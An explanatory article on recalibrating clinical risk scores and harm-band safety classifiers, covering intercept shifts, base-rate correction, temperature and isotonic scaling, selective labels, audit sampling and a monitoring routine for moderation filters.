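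Scores can also fail when doctors apply them to a new population. The Framingham scores, which predict coronary heart disease, were developed from data on the residents of one Massachusetts town. *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction Models in China, Japan, and Korea* reports that 8.0% of the Framingham men had a coronary event over ten years, compared with 1.5% of the men in a large Chinese study. For women, the figures were 2.8% and 0.6%.

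Risk scores can underestimate or overestimate risk. *Independent external validation of cardiovascular disease mortality in women* cites a review in which the ratio of predicted to observed risk ranged from 0.43 in a high-risk population to 2.87 in a lower-risk one. If those ratios held at a cut-point of 20%, people with a predicted risk of 20% would have a real risk of about 47% in the high-risk population and 7% in the lower-risk one.

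A locally built score isn't necessarily more accurate. *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested several scores on 79,497 people in China. An American score overestimated risk by 35% in men and 15% in women. The Chinese score, China-PAR, had a smaller error in men (18%) but a much larger one in women (48%).

The type of model seems to affect how fast a score drifts. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the next nine years. The share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% would be about a quarter too high. All seven kept their ability to rank patients but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression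 models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network.

Regression isn't necessarily a bad choice. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, found that one regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest.

### Four levels of calibration

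"Well calibrated" can mean several things. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before:

- **Mean.** The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate.
- **Weak.** The predictions are also neither too extreme nor too timid. Analysts check this with a calibration intercept, which should be 0, and a calibration slope, which should be 1. A negative intercept means the score overestimates risk. A slope below 1 means its high risks are too high and its low risks too low.
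- **Moderate.** Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the event, and likewise at every other predicted risk.
- **Strong.** The same holds for every combination of risk factors, so that smokers and non-smokers with a predicted 10% both have a real risk of 10%. Van Calster and colleagues call this level "utopic".

Mean calibration, in which the average predicted risk matches the overall event rate, is not enough to make risk bands accurate. Suppose a score gives 500 patients a 5% risk and another 500 a 35% risk, but 10% of the first group and 30% of the second have the event. The average prediction and the event rate are both 20%, yet patients in the low-risk group have twice their predicted risk. The calibration slope would be about 0.58, well below the ideal value of 1, which indicates that the predictions are too extreme.

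A weakly calibrated score can still predict too much risk in the middle of its range and too little at both ends. For a band's stated range to be trustworthy, the score needs moderate calibration, at least near the cut-points. Checking this requires a curve of observed against predicted risk, for which Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. At EuroSCORE's final death rate of 2.8%, it would take about 7,100 operations to reach 200 deaths.

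A difference in base rates doesn't always predict the direction of a model's error. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked coronary arteries, built on patients of whom 31% had the disease. When researchers tested it in Innsbruck, it overestimated risk, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a calibration slope of only 0.63. Because 44% of the Innsbruck patients had the disease, the base rates alone would have suggested that the model would underestimate risk.

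### The three repairs

Many clinical scores are logistic regressions. Each risk factor *x* has a weight *b*, and the score adds everything up to a total *L*, the log-odds of the event, which converts to a probability *p*:

$$L = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-L}}$$

The repairs replace *L* with a new total. The more numbers a repair has to estimate, the more patients with known outcomes it needs.

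| Repair | New total | Numbers to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift the intercept | *α* + *L* | 1 |
| Adjust intercept and slope | *α* + *βL* | 2 |
| Refit the model | *a*′ + *b*′₁*x*₁ + *b*′₂*x*₂ + … | One per risk factor, plus the intercept |

To shift the intercept, the analyst fits a logistic regression to data from new patients with the weight of *L* fixed at 1, as *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* describes. To adjust the slope as well, the analyst estimates that weight from the data, with *L* as the only variable, as in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*.

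The published calibration intercept usually comes from the regression with the weight fixed at 1, and the slope from the one where the weight varies. Putting Innsbruck's intercept of −1.04 and slope of 0.63 into the same formula would therefore give wrong risk estimates.

Shifting the intercept never changes how patients rank by risk, and neither does adjusting the slope as long as *β* is positive, but refitting the model can.

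### One patient, four risks

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* applies all three repairs to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The paper tests on Chinese patients and lists the weights for each version of the model.

Take a 70-year-old man who is having open surgery. His doctors expect his lung function afterwards to be 60% of normal, and he has none of the other risk factors. The original model starts at −2.465, adds 0.026 per year of age, 0.497 for being a man and 0.497 for open surgery, and subtracts 0.015 per point of lung function:

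$$L = -2.465 + 1.820 + 0.497 + 0.497 - 0.900 = -0.551$$

That is a risk of 37%. The table compares him with a 55-year-old woman who is having keyhole surgery and should keep 90% of normal lung function.

| Version | Man, 70, open surgery | Woman, 55, keyhole surgery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 37% | 8% |
| Intercept shifted | 23% | 5% |
| Intercept and slope adjusted | 30% | 4% |
| Refitted | 8% | 3% |

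The intercept shift is −0.654, which roughly halves every patient's predicted odds. Adjusting the slope as well multiplies every weight by 1.34, because the original predictions were too close together. The man's predicted risk goes back up to 30%, and the woman's falls a little further.

The refitted model puts the man's risk at only 8%, mostly because it multiplies the odds of complications by 0.4 for open surgery, where the original multiplied them by 1.6. This change might reflect which patients the surgeons chose for open operations, or it might be chance. Refitting improved the ranking very little, from an AUROC of 0.694 to 0.703, so there is little reason to trust the 8%.

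If a hospital called 10% to 25% medium, this man would be high, medium, high and low in turn.

The Framingham scores use a different formula, but the simplest way to recalibrate them is similar. If a share *S* of average people stay free of the disease for ten years, someone with *h* times the average hazard has a risk of 1 − *S*ʰ. Recalibration replaces *S* and the average levels of the risk factors with local values. If we take the event rates above as an average man's risk, a man with twice the average hazard has a risk of 1 − 0.92² = 15% in Framingham and 1 − 0.985² = 3% in China.

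### How much data each repair needs

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, measured how well each repair works with a given number of labels. They built a score from the 2015 round of a US school survey and applied it unchanged to four later rounds. They counted a score as closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows how often each repair achieved this in 50 runs with 1,000 labelled students, of whom around 100 had attempted suicide.

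| Survey | Intercept shifted | Intercept and slope adjusted | Refitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 labels, the intercept shift succeeded at least 92% of the time in every survey. With 250 labels, which included only about 19 to 27 students who had attempted suicide, refitting made even the ranking worse, and the intercept shift beat refitting in all 50 attempts.

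Routine updates can make a score's calibration worse, as the 2021 row shows. The frozen score was already closely calibrated that year, so shifting its intercept spoiled the calibration in 16% of attempts and refitting spoiled it in 32%. A newer score wasn't reliably better either. One built on the 2021 survey overestimated risk in 2023 by about as much as the one from 2015.

These results favour the intercept shift partly because the score's slope had stayed close to 1, so there was little else to repair. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a recent review, similarly concludes that simple recalibration often works about as well as more complex revision when a score still ranks patients well. *Learning from drops*, a recent review of cancer blood tests, recommends choosing the repair by the type of fault and the amount of data.

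Sometimes an intercept shift isn't enough. In *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, which covers lung inflammation after radiotherapy, the shift corrected the average but left the slope wrong, so the researchers had to adjust both. EuroSCORE probably needed refitting, because lowering every patient's risk by the same amount can't correct for risk factors that have changed by different amounts. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, found that the effect of an urgent operation had stayed fairly stable, while poor heart function and surgery on the thoracic aorta had become less dangerous than in the original model.

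A risk model doesn't always fail when individual risk factors change. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* compared two periods in Polish intensive care units and found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death had changed significantly. The model's calibration slope still stayed near 1 because the changes partly cancelled out, and only its intercept moved.

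Hospitals rarely make these repairs. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that their developers had updated only seven, four of them by recalibration. Developers had checked calibration when building just 18 of the 56.

### Repairing the probability or redrawing the band

All these repairs change the probability, but a guideline committee can instead leave it alone and move the cut-point for treatment. Either approach can lead to the same treatment decisions. In the lung surgery example, shifting the intercept by −0.654 and treating everyone above 20% selects the same patients as keeping the original score and treating everyone above 32%.

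Unlike recalibration, moving the cut-point leaves the risk estimate uncorrected. The man still hears that his risk is 37%, and he may decline an operation that he would accept at 23%. Anyone who uses the score for another purpose, such as comparing hospitals, also gets the wrong risk.

If neither the score nor the cut-point is adjusted, a score that overestimates risk can select too many patients for treatment. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British heart scores that ranked patients almost equally well. At the usual 20% cut-point, QRISK2, which was well calibrated, would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while a version of Framingham that overestimated risk would select 206.

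Adopting a better score in a guideline without considering the cut-points can change who gets treated just as much. In the table below, the new score is 45% lower than the old one for both people.

| Person | Old score | New score | Old score, 7.5% cut-point | New score, 7.5% cut-point | New score, 5% cut-point | Old score, 5% cut-point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 10% | 5.5% | Treated | Not treated | Treated | Treated |
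| Bob | 6% | 3.3% | Not treated | Not treated | Not treated | Treated |

Changing only the score takes Ann off treatment, and changing only the cut-point puts Bob on it. Changing both leaves the decisions as they were.

### The 2026 cut-points in the United States

American doctors recently changed the risk score they use to decide who should be offered statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The old score, the Pooled Cohort Equations, overestimated the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Its replacement, PREVENT, generally gives risks 40% to 50% lower. Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, cite earlier projections that using PREVENT with the old 7.5% cutoff would make about 14.3 million fewer adults eligible for statins.

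The guideline that adopted PREVENT in March 2026 also redrew the bands, and intermediate risk now starts at 5%. Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations*, applied both schemes to 6,098 people in a long-running American study called MESA. Their counts give the share of people in each band who had a heart attack or stroke, or died of coronary disease, during a median follow-up of ten years:

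| Band | Old range | Observed rate | New range | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Under 5% | 1.5% | Under 3% | 1.3% |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3.1% | 3% to 5% | 3.7% |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 7.2% | 5% to 10% | 7.5% |
| High | 20% or more | 12.8% | 10% or more | 12.7% |

The observed rates hardly changed between the two schemes. The rate for "high" was about 13% under both, but the old scheme defined "high" as a risk of at least 20%. Three of the four old bands had observed rates below their stated ranges, while all four new bands have rates within theirs.

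About 16% of participants still dropped at least one band, and 13% rose. Based on the risk cut-points alone, 506 people lost their statin recommendation and 215 gained one. Of those who lost it, 4.9% later had an event, compared with 5.6% of those who gained it, a difference that chance could easily explain. PREVENT ranked the participants no better than the old equations, so much of this movement probably reshuffled people with similar risks.

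The inputs a score includes can change whether more people move up or down. With the basic version of PREVENT, which leaves out a urine test, a blood sugar test and a measure of neighbourhood deprivation, more MESA participants moved up than down.

Overall, the share of MESA participants with a statin recommendation fell from 55.2% to 50.4%. Spitz and colleagues found that eligibility among US adults aged 30 to 79 rose from 39.8% to 54.3%. The two results are consistent because Saldivar Murphy and colleagues looked only at the risk bands. In the national data, the share of adults rated intermediate or high also fell, from 32.7% to 28.6%, but eligibility rose because the 2026 guideline added other grounds for recommending a statin, such as kidney disease or a high 30-year risk.

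Bands can also determine how intensively doctors treat someone. *The 2026 ACC/AHA Dyslipidemia Guideline* generally recommends LDL cholesterol below 100 mg/dL for people at borderline or intermediate risk and below 70 for people at high risk.

### Bands that depend on age

European cardiologists recalibrate the score by place and redraw the bands by age. SCORE2, their ten-year risk score for heart disease and stroke, has separate versions for four groups of countries, set to local disease rates. The 2021 European prevention guideline then gave the bands different cut-points at different ages:

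| Age | Low to moderate | High | Very high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | Under 2.5% | 2.5% to 7.5% | 7.5% or more |
| 50 to 69 | Under 5% | 5% to 10% | 10% or more |
| 70 and over | Under 7.5% | 7.5% to 15% | 15% or more |

A risk of 6% is therefore high at age 60 but low to moderate at 75, although the probability means the same at both ages. The bands differ because younger people have longer to benefit from treatment, and a single cutoff would leave most of them untreated and put nearly everyone over 70 on drugs. "High" in this scheme is a treatment recommendation, so the observed rate among people rated high isn't meant to be the same at every age.

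### What doctors can count

Recalibration works in medicine because the events are observable, their definition stays fixed and someone counts them. The MESA researchers tried to phone participants or their families every year and requested medical records for possible events. A committee judged each case against written criteria, which for a heart attack included blood markers, chest pain and electrocardiograms.

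When a hospital changes what it counts, a risk score can look faulty, just as a safety classifier can when a policy changes. Missing outcomes can have a similar effect. In the school survey, 20% of students had no recorded answer about suicide attempts in 2015, compared with only 4% in 2023, after the survey switched from paper to tablets. Ma and colleagues can't fully separate such changes from real changes in risk.

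Problems with input data can also affect calibration. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of AI systems in hospitals, found that calibration usually worsened before ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with missing or late data than with changes in the patients.

Counting outcomes can also take a long time. Surgeons know within weeks whether a patient survived, but checking a predicted ten-year risk takes ten years. MESA enrolled its participants between 2000 and 2002, so researchers are checking the 2026 cut-points partly against outcomes in people who received the medical care of the 2000s.

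### When treatment changes the outcome

An accurate risk score can appear too high when doctors act on it. Suppose a score correctly predicts that 1,000 people each have a 10% risk of an event without treatment. Doctors treat everyone above a cut-point of 9% with a drug that prevents a quarter of events, so 75 people have an event instead of 100. An analyst who ignores the treatment will conclude that the score is too high and lower it to 7.5%. Everyone then falls below the cut-point, doctors stop prescribing the drug, and the number of events goes back up to 100.

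*Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns that using a tool to assess patients with chest pain changes both who the patients are and how their risk factors relate to the outcome. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive care data in which acting on a model's predictions of kidney injury or death could also impair other existing models.

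Treatment is unlikely to explain all of the error in the old American equations. In MESA, people had only 50% to 64% of the events those equations predicted. If every participant had started a drug that prevents a quarter of events, they would still have had 75% of the predicted events. The results were similar when Saldivar Murphy and colleagues excluded the 16% of people who were already taking statins at the start, though this didn't exclude those who began later.

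To avoid this error, analysts have to record who received treatment and estimate what would have happened without it. That estimate depends on how well the treatment works and how many people take it, so the recalibrated score is only as accurate as those two figures.

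## Recalibrating and monitoring harm bands

Clinical recalibration methods apply to safety classifiers with almost no change in the mathematics, but labels are harder to get and some scores cannot be recalibrated.

### A worked case: the base rate falls from 10% to 1%

Suppose a forum's harassment classifier was well calibrated when 10% of posts were violations. Low starts at a score of 0.1, medium at 0.4 and high at 0.6, and the forum blocks medium and above. The forum then merges with a much calmer one, and the base rate falls to 1%. Violations look the same as before and so do harmless posts, so each band still gets the same share of each. The (invented) counts are per 10,000 posts:

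| Band | Average score | Violations, 10% base rate | Harmless | Observed rate | Violations, 1% base rate | Harmless | Observed rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 0.02 | 160 | 7,840 | 2% | 16 | 8,624 | 0.2% |
| Low | 0.24 | 240 | 760 | 24% | 24 | 836 | 2.8% |
| Medium | 0.50 | 300 | 300 | 50% | 30 | 330 | 8.3% |
| High | 0.75 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 30 | 110 | 21% |

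The correction multiplies the odds of every score by the change in the odds of the base rate, from π₀ to π₁:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

When the base rate falls from 10% to 1%, its odds fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. A score of 0.5, which has odds of 1:1, should therefore be corrected to odds of 1:11, or 8.3%. This is an intercept shift of −2.40 in log-odds, but it is calculated from the two base rates instead of fitted to labels. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction for medical models and states that it depends on the inputs within each class staying the same while only the class sizes change.

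The forum can correct the scores or move the cut-points. To keep medium starting at a 40% chance of a violation, it multiplies the odds at 0.4 by 11, which moves that cut-point to 0.88 on the old scale. Low then starts at 0.55 and high at 0.94.

Medium now means what it used to, but the filter catches very little. With the old cut-point it would block 500 posts, 60 of them violations. With the new one it might block 14, of which 7 are violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to block a harmless post. Blocking from a 40% probability makes sense if a miss is 1.5 times as bad. The old cut-point now corresponds to a probability of 5.7%, which makes sense if a miss is 16.5 times as bad. A forum that holds the second view should keep the old cut-point for its filter and stop telling reviewers that medium means a 50% chance of a violation.

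### Estimating the new base rate

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the new base rate. If 1,000 randomly chosen posts contain 10 violations, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected value of a 0.5 score could be from 5% to 14%.

Without labels, the flag rate is an unreliable guide to the base rate of violations, because the filter's error rates may have changed. Medium and above used to catch 60% of violations and 4.44% of harmless posts. If those rates still hold and the filter now flags 5% of all posts, the base rate is (5 − 4.44)/(60 − 4.44), or about 1%. But if the false-positive rate has risen to 5%, the same flag rate is consistent with no violations at all.

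A more refined method, expectation–maximisation (EM), starts with an estimate of the base rate, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the next estimate and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested it on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option it is given. On hate speech data with simulated changes in the class shares, EM lowered Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) by 1.8 percentage points, a small reduction given that its ECE was about 28 points before any shift. Recalibration on labelled examples lowered the error far more.

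### When the kind of violation changes as well

Now suppose the base rate fell for a different reason. The forum suspended the accounts that posted open insults, and most of the remaining harassment uses coded terms that the classifier scores low. There are still 100 violations per 10,000 posts, but they land in different bands:

| Band | Rate the correction predicts | Violations | Harmless | Observed rate |
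| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negligible | 0.2% | 60 | 8,624 | 0.7% |
| Low | 2.8% | 25 | 836 | 2.9% |
| Medium | 8.3% | 10 | 330 | 2.9% |
| High | 21% | 5 | 110 | 4.3% |

The correction is now about five times too high in the high band and almost four times too low in the negligible band. Estimating the base rate from the flags also fails, giving 0.2% instead of 1%.

Recalibrating on fresh labels could make the probabilities match the observed rates again, but they would all be below 5%, and low and medium would mean the same thing. The classifier can barely tell this kind of harassment from harmless posts, so the forum needs a different classifier. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes such changes as generally hard to adapt to, because the relationship between inputs and labels has changed in an unknown way.

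*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) applies the base-rate correction to a wave of adversarial content that raises the unsafe rate to 35%. This seems risky because people write adversarial content to look unlike the violations a classifier already detects. A small labelled sample is enough to check the correction. For the forum, the correction predicts 21 violations among 100 posts from the high band, but labellers would find about 4.

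### Choosing a repair

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one number. The log-odds of 0.5 are zero, so a score of 0.5 stays the same at any temperature, and this method can't make the correction to 8%. It suits scores that are too extreme in both directions. Hu found that using one temperature per model cut the ECE of six general-purpose moderators by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperature for Llama-3.1-8B was 9.0, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.62. No safe-or-unsafe verdict changed, because those depend only on which side of 0.5 the score is, but an item at 0.99 could easily drop from high to medium. Half of Hu's test items were harmful, so ordinary traffic would also need an intercept shift.

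**Platt scaling** fits a slope and an intercept to the log-odds, as in the recalibration of clinical scores. **Isotonic regression** fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. It sorts the items by score and merges neighbours wherever a higher score has a lower observed rate.

In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) compared these methods on Laya, a model that picks from a list of options. They divided 1,065 questions into four groups by type and number of options, fitted each method separately within each group, and averaged the groups' ECE. The average was 0.143 before recalibration.

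| Repair | Labels per group for a clear gain | ECE on the items used for fitting | ECE on other items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | 10 | 0.074 | 0.078 |
| Platt | 20 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Isotonic | 80 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

A "clear gain" means that the error fell below 65% of its initial value. The isotonic fit looked perfect on the data used to fit it but was no better than a single temperature on new items, which is consistent with overfitting to a cell with few items.

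However, ten labels won't be enough for a harm category. Laya was correct about 70% of the time, so even a small sample contained both right and wrong answers. If 2% of items are violations, ten random items have an 82% chance of containing none. The sample has to be large enough to include sufficient violations, and even an intercept shift can need around a hundred, as the suicide-attempt score showed.

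Older studies conflict on which recalibration method works better with small samples. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found Platt scaling better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found isotonic regression better with only tens of labels and very rare categories. It is safer to try both and compare them on labels not used to fit either.

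Those labels should come from the same traffic that the recalibrated classifier will rate. When Khan and Misri fitted temperatures on six of their seven question sets and tested on the seventh, the average error was 0.099, compared with 0.073 when they mixed the sets. On two of the seven sets, the fitted temperatures made calibration worse.

Using one temperature for all groups raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. One group was overconfident and another underconfident, so the shared temperature was wrong for both. A developer who fits one correction to hate speech and self-harm together risks the same result.

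**Separate cut-points** don't change the scores. Khan and Misri wanted Laya to answer only when it was confident enough to keep errors near 10%. With one cut-point for all groups, it answered 6.9% of the questions. Correcting the confidence scores first raised that to 46.3%, but using a separate cut-point for each group, without correcting the scores, reached 45.4%. For a developer who only wants to block text, separate cut-points per category or language probably give the most benefit for the effort.

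Four categories and five languages make 20 cells, so fitting a separate Platt slope and intercept in each requires 40 numbers. Sharing one slope across all cells and giving each its own intercept reduces this to 21. A cell with only a handful of violations can use an intercept fitted to its whole category until more labels come in.

| What has gone wrong | Repair to try | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
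| Only the base rate changed | Base-rate correction, or an intercept shift fitted to labels | The kind of violation changed too |
| Scores too extreme in both directions | Temperature | It leaves 0.5 where it is |
| Scores too extreme and also too high or too low | Platt | Too few violations in a cell |
| Errors that differ along the scale | Isotonic, with thousands of labels | Overfitting |
| The filter is too strict in one category or language | A separate cut-point | The scores stay wrong |

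### When no repair works

As with equating, no repair can separate items that the classifier gave the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) shows how severe this limit can be by comparing two guard models for text and images. One writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, while the other, ResponseGuard, gives a score immediately.

The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so a middle band would be nearly empty wherever its cut-points were. Recalibration could show that a score of 1 means, say, an 85% chance that the item is harmful, but it would still leave only two usable bands. The cut-point can't be tuned either. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless items to be flagged, the guard kept about a tenth of its sensitivity.

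Running the reasoning several times and counting the votes would do little to produce a graded score, because nearly all the votes would be unanimous. Na found that repeating the reasoning changed only 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

ResponseGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, and scaling its scores with a single temperature reduced this to 1.5%. The scores are spread out enough for bands to work, but good calibration doesn't guarantee a usable filter. When Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of a response and stopped at the first score above 0.5, this interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers. Each extra sentence is another chance for a score to exceed the cut-point, so a cut-point chosen for finished responses may be too low for unfinished ones.

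Scores can also be well spread and still lose their meaning on a new kind of input. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, trained a small guard model on the same safety cases in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. Part of the training penalised the model for being more confident about one version of a case than its record on the other versions justified. The researchers then set a confidence threshold so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass on the rest. On three new benchmarks it decided these shares:

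| Benchmark | Without the calibration penalty | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATBench (agent logs) | 34% | 73% |
| PolicyGuardBench (agent logs with a policy) | 42% | 78% |
| DynaBench (conversations with a policy) | 41% | 76% |

A team that planned to review 2,000 of every 10,000 cases would have had to review about 6,000. The model without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it kept because it kept only the easy ones.

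With a temperature fitted to the original data, expected calibration error (ECE) was still 12% to 22% on the new benchmarks, compared with 6% to 10% for the model trained with the penalty. Customers of a commercial service can't retrain its model, so when they start sending it agent logs, they need labeled agent logs to recalibrate its scores.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

The policy defines what counts as a violation, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compared a fast commercial moderation model's scores with the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. For comments the model scored at 0.97, on average only 49% of raters called them toxic. Isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary comments from 0.33 to 0.13. That is still surprisingly large for a method that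 can fit almost any rising curve. Perhaps Yadav fitted it to majority votes, or to the full dataset, which contains extra contested comments.

Recalibrating against majority votes seems to cause problems. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) found that scores recalibrated with a single label per item still failed to match the spread of human opinion in all nine tests, with both temperature scaling and isotonic regression. The mismatch was about 28 times as large for language as for images. A policy therefore has to specify whether a score of 60% means that 60% of people would object or that the official labeller has a 60% chance of objecting.

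Policies also change, so every label should be stored with a dated policy version. At each change, labellers should judge the same 200 or so items under both versions to show how much of any shift in the observed rates comes from the policy change. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes a similar practice, in which experts maintain a trusted set of labelled items and use it to manage policy changes and keep checking other labels.

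Blocked content may also never get a label. Suppose the forum learns about its mistakes only through appeals, and that 30% of wrongly blocked users appeal, compared with 5% of rightly blocked users. The 500 blocked posts then lead to 132 appeals over harmless posts and 3 over violations. Violations make up 2% of the appeals but 12% of the blocked posts, so recalibrating on appeals would make the scores much too low.

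Researchers call these selective labels. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, explain that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the data include everything the original decision was based on. Those corrections give more weight to the kinds of items that are rarely labeled, so they can't help with kinds that are never labeled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out the same problem in medicine, where doctors often learn whether a patient has a disease only if someone ordered the definitive test.

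A labeller can still read a blocked post, whereas nobody can find out what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment. Moderation loses this advantage when a prompt is blocked, because the chatbot never writes the response that the filter would have rated.

The solution is to audit a random sample from every band, including negligible. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that samples content at random, with riskier items more likely to be picked. A language model labels the sample, and the system weights the results to produce daily prevalence estimates with confidence intervals.

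The best way to divide labels between bands depends on what is being estimated. With 800 labels, the forum could estimate its 1% base rate to within about 0.7 percentage points from a plain random sample, 0.6 with 200 labels per band, and 0.5 with just over half of the labels in the negligible band. The last option is the most precise because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the negligible band.

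Users also adapt to the classifier, which patients rarely do with a risk score. Someone whose post is blocked can reword it until it goes through, and others can then copy the wording that worked. An unusual number of scores just below the cut-point is a warning sign. Harmful posts that the classifier misses completely end up in the negligible band, where reviewers will find them only through the random audit.

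### A monitoring routine

**What to log.** For each item in a random sample of traffic, and for everything blocked, the developer should keep:

- the text, if privacy rules allow, and whether it is a prompt or a response;
- the score in every category, unrounded, along with the band and severity level;
- the blocking setting and what the filter did;
- the language, the date, the classifier version and the chat model;
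- the policy version, once someone has labelled the item.

Rounding probabilities can make recalibration unreliable. Khan and Misri had probabilities rounded to four decimals, so many options came out as exactly zero, which has no log-odds. They replaced the zeros with a tiny number, and the best temperature for one group ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on the number they used.

Labeling 50 items per band in each category every month is a reasonable start. With four categories and four bands, that is 800 labels a month. With 50 labels, a rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is small enough to notice a very large drop. After three months, 150 labels reduce the margin to about 8 points, and the developer can consider moving a cut-point. In rare categories, it makes sense to label everything rated medium or high.

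**What triggers a re-check.** Most of the warning signs don't require new labels:

| Signal | What to do |
| --- | --- |
| A band's share of traffic leaves its usual weekly range | Label 100 fresh items from that band |
| Scores bunch up just below a cut-point | Label the items in the bunch |
| Anchor texts change band more often than they do between two runs of the same version | Treat it as a new classifier version |
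| The observed rate in a band leaves the agreed tolerance | Label more items, then recalibrate if the change holds up |
| The policy, chat model, language mix or input format changes | Audit before relying on the bands |

A hosted model's scores can vary a good deal between runs. Iqbal and colleagues sent Jev the same 500 examples from each dataset four times. It made the same choice for 96% to 99.8% of them, but it returned identical probabilities for only 19% to 87%, and some differed by as much as 0.29. An alarm triggered by any change in an individual score would therefore go off often.

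Checking 16 cells every month means 192 tests a year, and at the usual 5% level about ten would raise a false alarm. Setting the limit at three standard errors reduces this to about one false alarm every two years. Small drifts will take longer to detect, but that is probably worth accepting because needless recalibration can make a good score worse.

A re-check may lead to switching models instead of recalibrating, because Hu's results suggest that the best model can change with the base rate. At the models' default settings, OLMo-2-7B would make about 1,000 mistakes per 10,000 items at a 1% base rate, and Gemma-2-9B about 2,700. At a 50% base rate, OLMo would make about 3,200 and Gemma about 1,700.

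**When to pin a version.** Anyone who has fitted a correction or cut-point to a classifier version should pin that version if the vendor allows it. They can then compare a new version with the old one before switching. Pinning forever is a mistake, because an old classifier will miss new slang and the vendor will eventually retire it. If pinning isn't possible, rescoring the anchor texts every week limits how long an unannounced update can go unnoticed.

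Outsiders can't check harm bands whose cut-points are secret. Some services also don't return probabilities, which is why Hu couldn't calculate an expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.4 mini. A vendor that wanted outside scrutiny would publish its cut-points, a dated list of classifier versions, and the written policy behind its test labels. It would also keep each old version running for a few months after an update.

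The most useful addition would be the percentage of violations and the percentage of harmless items that fall in each band, for each category and language. In the forum's case, medium contains 30% of the violations and 3.3% of the harmless posts. A customer with a 5% base rate could use those figures to calculate that about 32% of its own medium items should be violations, then label 150 of them to check.
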